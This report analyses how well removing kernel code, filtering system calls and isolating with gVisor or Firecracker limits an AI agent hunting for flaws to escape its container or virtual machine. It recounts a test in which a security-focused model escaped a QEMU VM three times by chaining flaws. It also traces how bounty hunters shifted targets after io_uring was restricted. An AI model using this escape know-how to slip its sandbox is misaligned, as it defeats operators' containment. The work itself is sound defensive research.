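The law makes the five-component example more realistic. Suppose testers have already spent effort T on a component and fixed what they found, and an agent then spends effort b searching in the same way. On average, the agent finds K × ln(1 + b/T) flaws. If K is 1 and the number of flaws found follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of finding at least one is b/(T + b). The table compares an agent that spends 20 units on each of five equally good components with one that spends all 100 units on the only component left open.

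| Earlier testing of each component | Risk with five open | Risk with one open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 99.6% | 91% |
| 100 units | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 units | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 units | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Concentrating the agent's effort on one component never raises the risk here. It lowers the risk noticeably when the agent's total effort is comparable to the earlier testing, because returns then diminish during the search. When testers have done ten times as much work as the agent will, returns stay almost constant throughout its search, so closing four equally good components barely lowers the risk.

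The assumption most likely to fail is that the agent searches the way the testers did. Brady and colleagues describe debugging teams that quickly reach diminishing returns, then pass the program to another tester, who soon finds several important bugs. If a proxy's testers concentrated on ordinary downloads and the agent tries the administrative functions, the relevant T may be close to zero even though the product has been tested for years.

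*Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, by Ross Anderson (one of the three authors, not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study), considers what happens if hiding a program's source code makes its flaws λ times harder to find. If this hinders testers and attackers equally, the failure rate stays the same, because the testers will have removed fewer flaws. If only the attacker lacks the source, the attacker's success rate falls to K/(λt). An operator who runs an open-source proxy does not have this advantage over an agent that has seen the code.

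### A lone attacker against a large testing team

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Ross Anderson compares a lone attacker who can spend 1,000 hours a year on testing with a defender who benefits from 10 million. The product has a million flaws, and each takes, on average, a billion hours of testing to appear. Testing therefore reveals a flaw about once every 1,000 hours, so the attacker finds roughly one a year.

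On Anderson's inputs, the defender finds 10,000 flaws in that year (10 million hours at one flaw per 1,000 hours), so the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is 1%. Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and a 10% chance. After ten years the chance is still only about 10%, and the attacker has found about nine other flaws, whereas Anderson expects the defender to have found the attacker's first flaw by then. These corrections strengthen his argument that an attacker with a tiny fraction of the defender's resources can find something the defender has missed.

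The example depends on all the flaws being equally obscure, which is one of the cases where Böhme and Falk's law fails. Under the K/t law, an attacker who spends 1,000 hours after 10 million hours of similar testing can expect to find only K/10,000 flaws. Even if K were 100, the chance of finding one would be 1%. The lone attacker therefore does well when there are a huge number of similarly rare flaws, or when they look where the defender has not.

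The attacker's advantage also disappears if the defender can find nearly all the flaws, but most of the defender's benefit comes near the end of the search. In Anderson's example, a billion hours of testing would leave 37% of the original million flaws, and the attacker's average time to find a flaw would rise only from 1,000 hours to about 2,700. Ten billion hours would leave about 45 flaws and raise that time to 22 million hours.

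Anderson suggests several ways the defender's odds could improve. If only 1% of the flaws affect security, the attacker needs 100 helpers to keep finding one security flaw a year, which he considers a small obstacle. A change to the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, might remove a whole class of flaws at once. The security-critical part could also be made small enough for testers to find its bugs. If a small filter has 100 flaws that each take a million hours of testing to appear on average, the defender's 10 million hours would leave about a 1 in 200 chance that any flaw remains.

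If the attacker can also cover nearly everything, the ratio of the attacker's effort to the defender's stops mattering. An attacker with ten billion hours would almost certainly find at least one of the 45 flaws that an equally thorough defender had left in the large product. The defender then has to remove every usable flaw, as in the exhaustive limit. Whether a real product can ever be free of usable flaws is a separate question.

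### What a long search without a finding shows

If a tester sends n independent random inputs and none exposes a flaw, then at 95% confidence the chance that the next input exposes one is below about 3/n. For 973 million inputs, the length of the campaign on libjpeg-turbo, that limit is about 3 in a billion. But someone who sends another 973 million inputs of the same kind could still expect up to three crashes. A clean campaign is therefore good evidence that a much shorter search would find nothing, but weak evidence that an equally long one would find nothing.

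AFL's inputs are not independent, however. AFL and LibFuzzer keep any input that reaches new code and build further inputs from it, so the chance of reaching a particular flaw can rise as the campaign continues. Ten minutes into a campaign on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements. Böhme extrapolated that coverage would be 71.7% five minutes later, but it was 83.3%, probably because one input had led AFL to a large area of new code.

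Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the usual estimators substantially understate the remaining risk in adaptive fuzzing campaigns. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer before the risk is actually that low.

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, measured errors in both directions on eight programs. With non-adaptive fuzzing, the Good–Turing estimate was usually too high, because one unusual input can reach a thousand new blocks of code, each of which counts as a singleton. Lee and Böhme instead counted the inputs that contain singletons, which cut the typical error to about a fifth.

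Even so, the estimate was far above the actual chance of triggering a bug. On four programs with findable bugs, its average error was between 38 and 348 times that chance, mainly because most new code that a fuzzer reaches has no bug. Overestimating the chance is safer than underestimating it, but it makes a low risk hard to demonstrate.

Adaptive fuzzing was harder to assess. One existing estimator underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of at least 100 on every program, and by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Lee and Böhme's estimator overestimated it by a factor of about 33 on average. The two estimates for the same campaign could therefore differ by a factor of nearly 90,000.

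### Agents that read code and remember

AI agents are more adaptive than any of these fuzzers. A fuzzer might need a trillion random requests to trigger a flaw that an agent can spot by reading one function. Böhme and Falk quote a practitioner, Cornelius Aschermann, who objects that a flaw's difficulty is not fixed, and that better feedback and better ways of changing inputs can cut the effort needed to find it by orders of magnitude. Agents and fuzzers may therefore differ in which flaws they find easy, and years of fuzzing may have removed few of those that are easy for an agent.

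Agents can also combine minor flaws. Suppose a breach needs two unrelated conditions, and a random request has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting each. A fuzzer that saves nothing between requests would need about a trillion requests to meet both at once. If an agent can find one condition, record it, and then look for the other, it needs about two million. Fuzzers that save useful inputs get some of this benefit, but an agent can also work out why two findings might work together in a breach.

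Combining flaws could even make returns increase for a while, because the number of combinations grows faster than the number of flaws. Ten minor flaws form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs will be useless, but an agent that seems to have stalled after finding several flaws that are harmless on their own may be close to a breach. The fuzzing curves do not measure this, because they count flaws and crashes one at a time.

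The sampling model fits better if each complete run of an agent, instead of each request, counts as one draw. Suppose an operator starts 200 runs from the same instructions, with no shared memory, and six flaws each turn up in exactly one run. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run finds a new flaw is then at most 3%. Each flaw has a roughly stable chance of appearing in a run, so the argument for diminishing returns applies again. That argument fails if the agent can leave notes for other runs or the operator installs a better model.

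Tests that put language models inside fuzzers give mixed evidence on how soon returns diminish. *FunFuzz* (2026) presents a fuzzer that uses a language model to evolve test programs for the compiler GCC. It was still finding new failures at the end of a 24-hour campaign. Fuzz4All, an earlier fuzzer, levelled off sooner, and another tool, Kitten, slowed late in the run. The other tools missed many of the failures that *FunFuzz*'s system found, so there were still flaws to find when Fuzz4All levelled off. These failures were compiler bugs, and the campaign lasted only a day, whereas an operator might leave a proxy exposed for months.

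AISLE, a security company, argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each improvement in AI exposes flaws that earlier tools could not reach. Its example is OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library in which a decade of continuous automated analysis has kept finding flaws. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view, and some of those flaws could have come from new code. But if AISLE is right, giving the agent a new model makes the return on searching the same component high again.

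### What AI systems spend per flaw

The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, showed how much AI searches cost. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the competition, teams built systems that use language models to find and patch flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help.

According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the final covered 28 code repositories and 54 million lines of code. The organisers planted 70 flaws, and the systems found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The affected project's maintainers found and fixed one of these at the same time, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and language models for their systems, including $82,000 on the models.

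The competition's best-known figure, $152, is the average cost per successful task, not per flaw. A task could be demonstrating that a flaw exists, patching it, reporting it in a standard format, or a bundle of these. At that average, the $359,000 total would pay for about 2,360 successes, so many of them must have concerned the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 72 distinct flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw, which includes the cost of patching, the duplicated work of competing teams, and the effort spent on the 16 planted flaws that no system found. A single system looking only for flaws might have spent much less on each.

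The success rate also depends on which count is used. DARPA reports that teams found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% at the semifinal in August 2024. The 86% matches 54 out of 63, the number of challenges ARPA-H gives for the final, whereas 54 out of 70 is 77%. Either way, the improvement was large, though the systems, budgets and challenges all changed between the two rounds.

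The $5,000 average cannot show whether the cost of each new flaw rises as steeply as in fuzzing. Suppose a system finds ten flaws for $50,000, and each costs twice as much as the one before. The first flaw costs about $49 and the last about $25,000, but the average is the same as if every flaw cost $5,000. To find out how the cost changes, researchers would have to run the same system on the same component with several budgets, as some escape tests do with token limits.

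The competition also spread its effort over 28 repositories, whereas an agent behind a proxy can put all its effort into one program. If the effort needed to find each new bug rises as it does in fuzzing, the competition mostly measured the early part of many searches, when bugs are easier to find. An agent that can reach five little-tested services has a similar advantage, because it can look for the easy bugs in each. Closing four of the services would mostly remove that advantage.

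An operator who uses the $5,000 average to decide how large a budget an agent can safely have could set it too high. The agent needs only the cheapest flaw in its particular proxy, which may cost less to find than the average. The final took place in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the same flaws would probably cost less to find now.

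## Experiments that remove code and system calls

While fuzzing campaigns vary the search effort on an unchanged program, other researchers remove parts of a program or block some of the calls into it, then measure what an attacker could still use. Much of this work concerns the kernel, which an agent in a container can attack without using the network.

### A kernel with only the features in use

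Linux distributors don't know what their users will run, so they switch on almost every feature. In *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring* (2013), Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues built kernels containing only what a particular machine needs. They recorded which kernel functions ran while the machine did its usual work, and worked out which of the kernel's 11,000 configuration options those functions depend on. They then compiled a new kernel with few other options enabled. They manually added eight necessary options that the recording had missed.

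Researchers removed kernel code from a web server and from a workstation that shares files over a network. The web server's kernel shrank from 8,670 source files to 1,121, and the server answered requests about as fast as before.

Removing code that no attacker could run achieves little, so the researchers also measured which kernel code a sandboxed program can reach. They drew the kernel's call graph, a map of which functions call which. They counted a function as reachable if a chain of calls leads to it from a system call without passing through a check for privileges the attacker lacks.

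| Reachable from a sandbox | Web server, standard kernel | Web server, tailored | Workstation, standard kernel | Workstation, tailored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 92,244 | 15,575 | 96,064 | 21,561 |
| Lines of code | 2,403,022 | 425,361 | 2,465,202 | 550,669 |
| Functions with a past flaw | 485 | 203 | 524 | 276 |

On the web server, tailoring removed 82% of the reachable lines but only 58% of the functions that developers had changed to fix a flaw with a CVE number. One flaw, in a rarely used type of network socket, let local users gain extra privileges. The workstation didn't need that socket type, so tailoring removed it from the kernel, which would have prevented the flaw.

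Kurmus and colleagues also calculated that about 2.06 million lines would remain reachable on the web server if an operator kept the standard kernel but perfectly isolated all its loadable modules, the optional parts that Linux can add while running. Combining this isolation with tailoring would leave 420,000 lines, hardly fewer than tailoring alone, because the two measures mostly remove the same code. An operator who adds up the benefits of several restrictions may therefore count some benefits twice.

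### What the counts leave out

Lines of code are easy to count, but counting them gives every line the same weight, however likely it is to contain a flaw. Like the attack-surface scores, the total falls when somebody removes a security check.

The number of reachable functions is a better measure because it excludes code the attacker cannot run. But a path in the call graph does not prove that an attacker can supply data that makes the kernel follow it, and a function the attacker can reach may have no flaws.

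Past flaws were at least real, but the record includes only those that somebody found and reported. People look hardest at the code they use most. A function with a history of flaws might be badly written, or it might now be safer than the functions around it because many people have checked it.

In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) chose not to judge tools by the past flaws they remove. Installing a patch for a known flaw is usually easier and less risky than cutting out the code around it. Cutting code helps against an unknown flaw only if the flaw happens to be in a part the user doesn't need, and nobody can tell afterwards whether it was. A tool that removed ten old flaws in a test may therefore remove none of the flaws that matter to the next user.

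This objection is weaker for zero-days, because removing unneeded code is one of the few defenses an operator has against them, even if the operator can't measure the benefit.

### Fewer system calls for a container

An operator can also make kernel code unreachable without rebuilding the kernel by using seccomp, a Linux filter that refuses whichever system calls the operator chooses. The conference poster *Transparent Temporally-Specialized System Call Filters* (Rossi, Beretta and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsers, container software and sandboxing tools use seccomp widely, but that precise filters often require significant changes to the application.

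To find out which system calls a container needs, researchers can run its software and record the calls, or inspect the code for every call it might make. Recording misses rare events. The web server Nginx, for example, deletes old cached files only when its cache is full, so a short recording would omit the call that deletes files, and a filter based on that recording would break the server weeks later. Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, in *Confine* (2020), therefore record only which programs a container starts in its first 30 seconds, and then inspect the code of those programs. They concluded that Nginx needs 160 system calls, while an earlier study based on recordings had found 76. Kang, Marin and colleagues, in *BEACON* (2025), still use recording, but take the container's environment into account.

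Ghavamnia and colleagues tested their system, Confine, on 150 ready-made container images. It blocked at least 145 of the kernel's 326 system calls in about half of the containers and at least 100 in the rest. Docker's default filter blocks 49. With Confine's filters, 146 of the 150 containers still worked.

The Confine paper then traced past kernel flaws through the call graph to see which ones an attacker could reach only through blocked calls. Docker's default filter already stops 25 of these flaws, and Confine stopped another 51 in at least one image. The paper's breakdown by system call implies that the average container gained protection from only about 13 of those 51.

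Of the 51 flaws, 26 can be reached through a single system call, ioctl, which Confine could block in only one image. Programs use ioctl to send commands to many kinds of device, so it gives access to code in a great many drivers. An operator could block 200 other calls and still leave those 26 flaws reachable. A package proxy that serves several registries may similarly expose a lot of code through one interface.

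### Withdrawing calls after startup

A server needs some system calls only while it starts, for instance to launch its worker processes. In *Temporal System Call Specialization for Attack Surface Reduction* (2020), Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues block these calls once the server begins answering requests. OpenAI's Codex similarly turns off internet access after the setup scripts have run.

The researchers tested six widely used servers on a kernel with 333 system calls. A fixed filter left each server between 90 and 127 calls, and the two-stage filter reduced this to between 76 and 97. For Nginx, it removed only seven more. But the extra calls the two-stage filter removed were often ones attackers particularly want. Across the six servers, the fixed filter blocked 35 of 102 possible cases of a dangerous call, and the two-stage filter blocked 53.

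The researchers also collected 567 payloads, the short programs that an attacker runs after taking over a server. An attacker who finds one system call blocked may use another that does the same job, so the researchers generated variants with such substitutions, for a total of 1,726. A variant counted as blocked if the filter refused any call it needed. The two-stage filter blocked 72% to 85% of the variants, depending on the server, while the fixed filter blocked 53% to 73%.

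These percentages probably overstate the protection, because an attacker needs only one variant that works. Depending on the server, between 260 and 478 variants still had every call they needed. The filter was weakest against payloads that perform system operations such as reading files. It blocked only 32% to 58% of those, because the servers have to use files themselves. Ghavamnia and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may find more creative ways to use the remaining calls than swapping one for another.

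Both filters also depend on knowing in advance what the software will do. Confine assumes that a container runs one main application for its whole life, which is reasonable for a database but not for a coding agent. The agent may install a compiler mid-task and run a program it has just written. The operator has to permit every call these programs might need or accept that some tasks will fail. Filters for agents will therefore probably block fewer calls than these experiments suggest.

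### Programs with the unused code cut out

Debloating tools remove code from ordinary programs. Some of this code is useless to everyone, such as library functions the program never calls, and some is useless only to certain users, such as support for an obsolete file format. If an operator's agents install only Python packages, the proxy's code for JavaScript packages belongs in the second group.

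Brown and colleagues ran ten debloating tools on 20 programs, from small command-line utilities to the Nginx web server. On the ten medium and large programs, only 22% of attempts produced a passable result. The researchers also compared how the original and reduced programs responded to the same inputs. Only 13% of all attempts produced a program that behaved correctly and handled unexpected input. Two of the tools made the program files larger on average, and two others added libraries that the original programs had not used. By the study's measures, the tools typically did not improve security significantly.

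Brown and colleagues had built two of the ten tools themselves, but one of these failed on every program, so they do not appear to have favoured their own work. The results show that automatic tools are bad at making complex programs smaller, but they leave open whether smaller programs are safer. A package proxy is a complex program, so an operator would probably do better to switch off unneeded functions in its configuration, as Kurmus and colleagues did with the kernel, or to choose a simpler proxy.

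The security metrics in that study come from an earlier dispute about reusable code. If a program's defences stop an attacker from inserting new code, the attacker may be able to link fragments of the program's own code instead. Researchers call these fragments gadgets, and many debloating papers report how many gadgets a tool removed.

Brown and Pande (2019) argue in *Is Less Really More?* that this count is a poor guide to security. Suppose a program has 10,000 fragments and an attack needs one of each of five kinds. A tool could remove 9,000 fragments without preventing the attack if the other 1,000 include all five kinds. Many tools also create new fragments, because rewriting a program changes its machine code, so the remaining fragments can become more useful to an attacker even as the total falls.

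Brown and Pande propose replacing the count with four measures: the range of operations the fragments can perform, how easily an attacker can combine them, whether certain special-purpose types are available, and how many fragments stay in the same place as before. In one case study, they used the measures to find where debloating had made a program worse, then adjusted the settings and tried again. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the damage if they check for it. The 2023 comparison used the same four measures and found little benefit from debloating, but Brown co-wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

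Confine avoids the problem by blocking system calls instead of removing code. Its filter leaves the program's code unchanged, so it cannot create new fragments. Closing a network route does not create them either, for the same reason. Brown and Pande's argument therefore counts against tools that rewrite programs, but not against closing interfaces in general. It would matter to an operator who planned to run such a tool on a package proxy.

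### The code behind a narrow interface

An operator who cannot remove the kernel code can instead put a layer between it and the agent. Google's gVisor is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts a container's system calls and handles most of them itself, with some help from the host. Amazon's Firecracker runs each workload in a small virtual machine. Both need far fewer system calls from the host than an ordinary container does.

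In *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020) measured how much of the host's kernel these designs still use. They ran four simple workloads (calculation, networking, memory and files) for ten minutes each and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines executed at least once.

| Setup | System calls allowed, of about 350 | Host kernel lines that ran |
|---|---|---|
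| No isolation | All | 63,163 |
| Linux containers | All but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 91,161 |
| Firecracker | 36 | 77,392 |

gVisor allows 83% fewer calls than Linux containers, yet slightly more host code ran beneath it. Firecracker allows 88% fewer, and only 15% less code ran. Both ran more host code than programs with no isolation at all.

One reason is that gVisor still relies on the host for memory, files and the network. It has its own networking software, but in the network test about 19,000 lines of the host's networking code still ran beneath it, and about 17,700 of those also ran beneath Linux containers. Another reason is that isolation itself requires code. Both gVisor and Firecracker used the part of the Linux kernel that supports virtual machines, which containers barely used.

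gVisor may still be safer than a container, because the study recorded only which lines ran during normal work, and a hostile program would not restrict itself to normal work. An agent inside a container can make some 300 different system calls with any arguments, so it could probably reach much more of the host's kernel than these workloads did. An agent inside gVisor does not make calls to the host directly, and would usually have to take over gVisor's kernel before it could choose them freely.

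The agent also gets fewer chances to reach the host. In the memory test, a central memory function in the host kernel ran over a million times for containers but only 5,382 times for gVisor and 3,741 times for Firecracker. Anjali and colleagues say that coverage under simple workloads gives only a hint about security. Still, their results show that a short list of permitted calls can have a lot of code behind it.

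### What happens when the attacker searches the rest

Nearly all of these studies test a smaller system against known flaws or existing attacks. The payload variants are a partial exception, since they allow for an attacker who makes substitutions. But none of the researchers gave an attacker both the full system and the reduced one, with the same budget for each, and compared the results. The studies therefore cannot show whether an attacker who loses access to part of a system will find more flaws in what remains.

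The kernel figures allow a rough estimate. The web server's standard kernel has 2.4 million reachable lines, which include 485 functions that once had a flaw, or about 20 per 100,000 lines. The tailored kernel has 203 such functions in 425,000 lines, or about 48 per 100,000. Suppose those flaws were still there, and an agent read the reachable code in random order and recognised every flaw it came to.

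| Lines read | Flawed functions found, standard kernel | Flawed functions found, tailored kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20 | 48 |
| 425,000 | 86 | 203 |
| 1,000,000 | 202 | 203 |
| 2,400,000 | 485 | 203 |

An agent that stops early would find more than twice as many flaws in the tailored kernel as in the full one, because it would spend less time on code with few flaws. It would find fewer flaws in the tailored kernel only if it read more than a million lines. As in the five-component example, removing code helps only an agent that does not already know where to look.

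The estimate depends on unknown flaws being distributed like known ones, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Kurmus and colleagues suspect that heavily used code has more recorded flaws because more people examine it, and that unused code still contains many that are easy to find. They point to earlier studies in which drivers, many of which are rarely used, had more bugs than other parts of the kernel. If the removed code was more flawed than the code that was kept, tailoring would also have helped against an agent that stops early.

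Their data do not settle this. They write that functions in the tailored kernel had fewer past flaws on average than the functions they removed, but their table implies the reverse. About 1.3% of the functions that remained reachable on the web server had a past flaw, compared with 0.4% of those that tailoring made unreachable.

A direct test of displacement would use flaws unknown to the agent, some in the code to be removed and some in the code to be kept. Researchers would run the same agent many times on the full and reduced versions, with several budgets. Displacement would occur if the agent found more flaws in the retained code after the rest was removed. Comparing the share of runs that ended in a breach on each version would show whether these extra finds outweighed the flaws removed.

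## What deployed containers, virtual machines and browsers show

Companies have run uncontrolled versions of that test by closing an interface on a product that skilled attackers were already studying. The attackers' responses are some of the best evidence on displacement, although the software, the rewards and the attackers changed over the same years. The kind of boundary the attacker has to cross also matters.

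### What the agent faces at each boundary

A container shares the host's kernel, so an agent may need only one kernel flaw to escape. In a virtual machine, an agent that takes over the guest operating system must still attack whatever the guest uses to reach real hardware.

*A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025) describes how a virtual machine, or guest, communicates with the hypervisor. When the guest tries to use a device, the hypervisor interrupts it and forwards the request to a device emulator, a program that imitates disks, network cards and other hardware. The emulator then returns the result to the guest. Some guests can also request services directly from the hypervisor through hypercalls. An agent inside the guest can therefore send data to the emulated devices, the hypercall interface and the hypervisor code that handles interruptions.

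This can still be a large attack surface. QEMU, a device emulator that many Linux systems use, emulates hardware from several decades. In 2015 a researcher disclosed a serious flaw, nicknamed VENOM, in its virtual floppy drive, which few users still needed.

Amazon's Firecracker is an attempt to offer virtual machines as few devices as possible. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), the company first built Lambda, its service for running customers' code, on traditional virtual machines for security, but could not make them start and scale as fast as customers wanted. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how the developers started with an emulator that Google wrote for ChromeOS and removed code, including support for USB devices, graphics and shared folders. They ended with fewer than half as many lines, about 50,000,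 compared with QEMU's 1.4 million. Each virtual machine gets a disk, a network card, a serial console and a rudimentary keyboard controller.

Having fewer devices does not shrink the rest of Firecracker's boundary, which includes KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel, as well as a good deal of other host code. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a kernel flaw let a guest read host memory in Vercel's live sandbox service, which uses Firecracker. Researchers ran code on the host only in lab tests.

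Leaving an optional feature off protected some cloud providers from another recent flaw. In November 2026 the security firm Terra Security revealed that it had read about 127 GB of a server's memory from inside its own virtual machine at DigitalOcean, a cloud provider. The flaw was in KVM's support for nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run another one inside it. According to The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026), the flaw affected only AMD hosts with nested virtualization switched on. Many of the cloud providers the researchers surveyed had left the feature off for AMD machines.

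This flaw had been in the kernel for almost four years, but attackers could not have used it on those providers' hosts, however long they searched. The providers were protected from it without having to know it existed. This is the simplest form of the argument for closing interfaces, though it doesn't show whether attackers without nested virtualization would have found another flaw in KVM.

### Fuzzing the simulated hardware

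Researchers have built fuzzers that run inside a virtual machine and send requests to its devices. *NecoFuzz* (2025), which presents a fuzzer for nested virtualization, reviews several of them. They differ mainly in how they choose the next request.

| Fuzzer | Method | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| HYPER-CUBE (2020) | Sends random requests very fast, without tracking which code they reach | 54 new bugs |
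| Nyx (2021) | Uses people's descriptions of each device's protocol | 44 new bugs |
| Morphuzz (2022) | Works out which addresses each device uses | 110 crashes in 33 devices |
| ViDeZZo (2023) | Tracks how one message to a device depends on others | 28 new bugs |
| HyperPill (2024) | Starts from a snapshot of a running hypervisor | 26 new bugs |

Finding a flaw could take little machine time. HYPER-CUBE rediscovered VENOM in under five minutes, although the flaw had been in QEMU for about 11 years before its disclosure in 2015. *VIA* (2021) tested the same boundary from the other side, using simulated hardware to send hostile data to the guest's drivers. Its sessions usually lasted between a few minutes and several hours, and it found 50 new bugs in 22 drivers. Those bugs would help a malicious host attack a guest, not help a guest escape, but they suggest that programmers on each side had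 trusted the other side too much.

These results support removing devices, because they contained flaws that a modest search could find. But an agent probably could not use most of the bugs to escape, because a request that crashes the emulator usually just stops the virtual machine.

The series also fits the earlier point about changing testers. Morphuzz found all 44 crashes that earlier tools had reported and 66 more, but it tested about twice as many devices, so some of the extra crashes must have come from wider coverage. HyperPill still found bugs in QEMU after at least four other research groups had fuzzed it. An operator who keeps one well-tested device should therefore expect a new search method to find a bug in it.

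All these fuzzers focused on devices. *NecoFuzz* points out that nested virtualization relies on special processor instructions instead, so tools that send device requests never reach its code. The DigitalOcean flaw was in that code, and years of fuzzing the devices had not removed it. One flaw is not enough to conclude that nested virtualization is worse than the devices.

### What an escape costs

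Since 2024 Google has run kvmCTF, a contest for attacks on the KVM hypervisor. Google (2024) set the reward for a full escape from a virtual machine at $250,000. Reading arbitrary host memory earns $50,000 and crashing the host $20,000. Google's contest for other kernel flaws, kernelCTF, offers $21,337 for its main target, plus bonuses that can bring the total to $71,337. Google therefore pays about 3.5 times as much for a full virtual-machine escape as for the best kernel exploit.

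This is only weak evidence that escaping a virtual machine is harder. Google sells virtual machines to customers who share hardware, so it may pay more simply because an escape would hurt it more.

Prizes at Pwn2Own, a contest where researchers attack products on stage, are just as hard to interpret. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) records a $200,000 award for an escape from VMware ESXi, a hypervisor for data centres, that also ran code in another customer's virtual machine. A second contestant failed to get an ESXi exploit working in the time allowed. A Linux privilege escalation exploit that combined two flaws earned only $5,000 at the same event, partly because it came in the fourth round and Pwn2Own pays less for later wins against the same target.

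Counting escapes is no better than comparing prices. Nguyen Hoang Thach, who won the 2026 award, had also broken ESXi at the previous year's event (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*). Two escapes by one person may reflect that person's skill more than the hypervisor's weakness. *Pwn2Own Vancouver 2024* (Childs, 2024) announces the contest's first Docker escape, but this does not mean Docker had been unbreakable until then.

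AI has made old prices even less informative. In 2026 an AI system found a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail, which affects the major distributions and can help an attacker escape a container. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes, reports that this took the system about an hour. A broker had previously advertised up to $500,000 for the best Linux zero-days. SecurityWeek reports that Google changed its bounties in 2026 so that payouts for individual bugs may fall, although it expected to spend more in total. A price that falls because many people have started using AI is little help in comparing one component with another.

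In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, Dinaburg (2026), of the security firm Trail of Bits, describes asking GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine. By Dinaburg's count, the model escaped three times, and Dinaburg tightened the setup after each of the first two escapes.

In the first attempt, the agent used a flaw in the host's kernel that had become public a few weeks earlier. The host froze after about an hour, which barely counts as an escape. Dinaburg then updated the kernel, and the agent combined two networking-library flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. Finally, Dinaburg rebuilt QEMU and the library from the newest source code, with only the features the machine needed. After about 12 hours, the agent escaped using three zero-days and one older flaw whose fix was missing from the host's kernel.

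The third attempt is a small example of displacement. According to the log, the agent first tried a print server on the host, where another layer of security stopped it, and then flaws in the processor, which proved too unreliable. It turned to the source code of the kernel and QEMU only after that. Closing the easier routes made the agent look harder at the rest and increased the time it needed from an hour to half a day, but it still escaped.

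Dinaburg updated the software and removed features at the same time, so the extra hours cannot be attributed to either change alone. The setup also favoured the agent, which started outside the virtual machine, on a host whose protections against processor flaws were switched off. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker offered some containment, though vulnerabilities remained.

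### Google restricts io_uring

Google's kernel bounty provides the closest thing to a natural experiment on displacement. The Linux feature io_uring is a single interface with a lot of code behind it. It lets programs queue many file and network operations and hand them to the kernel together, which is faster than making a separate system call for each.

Google (2023) reported that 60% of the past year's submissions to its Linux kernel exploit reward programme had exploited io_uring, a kernel interface for input and output. The programme had paid $1.8 million since it began, about $1 million of it for io_uring exploits. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences had also used io_uring. Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, announced that Google had therefore disabled it in ChromeOS and on its production servers and blocked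 Android apps from reaching it.

io_uring did not account for anything like 60% of the kernel's known flaws. Cook (2024), in *A Decade of Low-hanging Fruit in the Linux Kernel*, sorted one common type, in which the kernel goes on using memory it has already released, by the part of the code responsible. Two io_uring entries account for 19 flaws on a list of more than 270, or about 7%. These records cover many years and io_uring has existed only since 2019, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, the researchers seem to have preferred io_uring for reasons beyond its number of flaws. Google noted that it gave attackers unusually powerful tools once they had found one.

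After the restriction, the researchers moved to other targets. A popular one was nftables, the part of Linux that filters network traffic. *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (Zer0Con, 2024) reports nearly 40 successful contest entries based on nftables flaws. Google then switched off nftables too on the contest's main target, starting with kernel version 6.6. The conference talk *Clash, Burn, and Exploit* describes its speakers' rush to finish an exploit just before that happened.

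Researchers next exploited ipset, a neighbouring component that was still enabled (u1f383, 2025, *cve 2024 53141 an oob write vulnerability in netfilter ipset*). Many of the flaws that contestants exploited from late 2024 were in net/sched, the code that decides when to send network packets, according to *from zero to emo my journey of many failures in kernelCTF* (u1f383, 2025). While studying a known flaw there, u1f383 found two new ones, but other contestants exploited both first. Several people had evidently moved to the same small area and were finding the same flaws.

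This looks like displacement in the strict sense, because the researchers found flaws in net/sched that they might otherwise have left alone. The flaws probably existed already. Cook lists 14 of the common memory flaws in net/sched, the same number as in io_uring's main file. Net/sched was already a promising place to search when easier targets were still open.

The contest results can't show whether the closures reduced the total number of exploits, because the rules limit how many can win. On the main target, Google pays only for the first exploit of each kernel version and changes the version every two to four weeks, which allows between 13 and 26 winners a year. The number of winners could have stayed the same even if the supply of exploits had halved from 100 to 50. A very large fall would have left some versions unbroken, but *More Bang for Your Bug* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2024)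 reports a public exploit for every kernel version the contests had used.

Rewards are another confounder. On some targets where io_uring still works, Google pays $21,000 for an exploit that avoids both io_uring and user namespaces, but $10,500 for one that uses either. User namespaces give ordinary programs some administrator-like powers and expose more kernel code. A contestant might therefore avoid io_uring for the larger reward, even where it is available.

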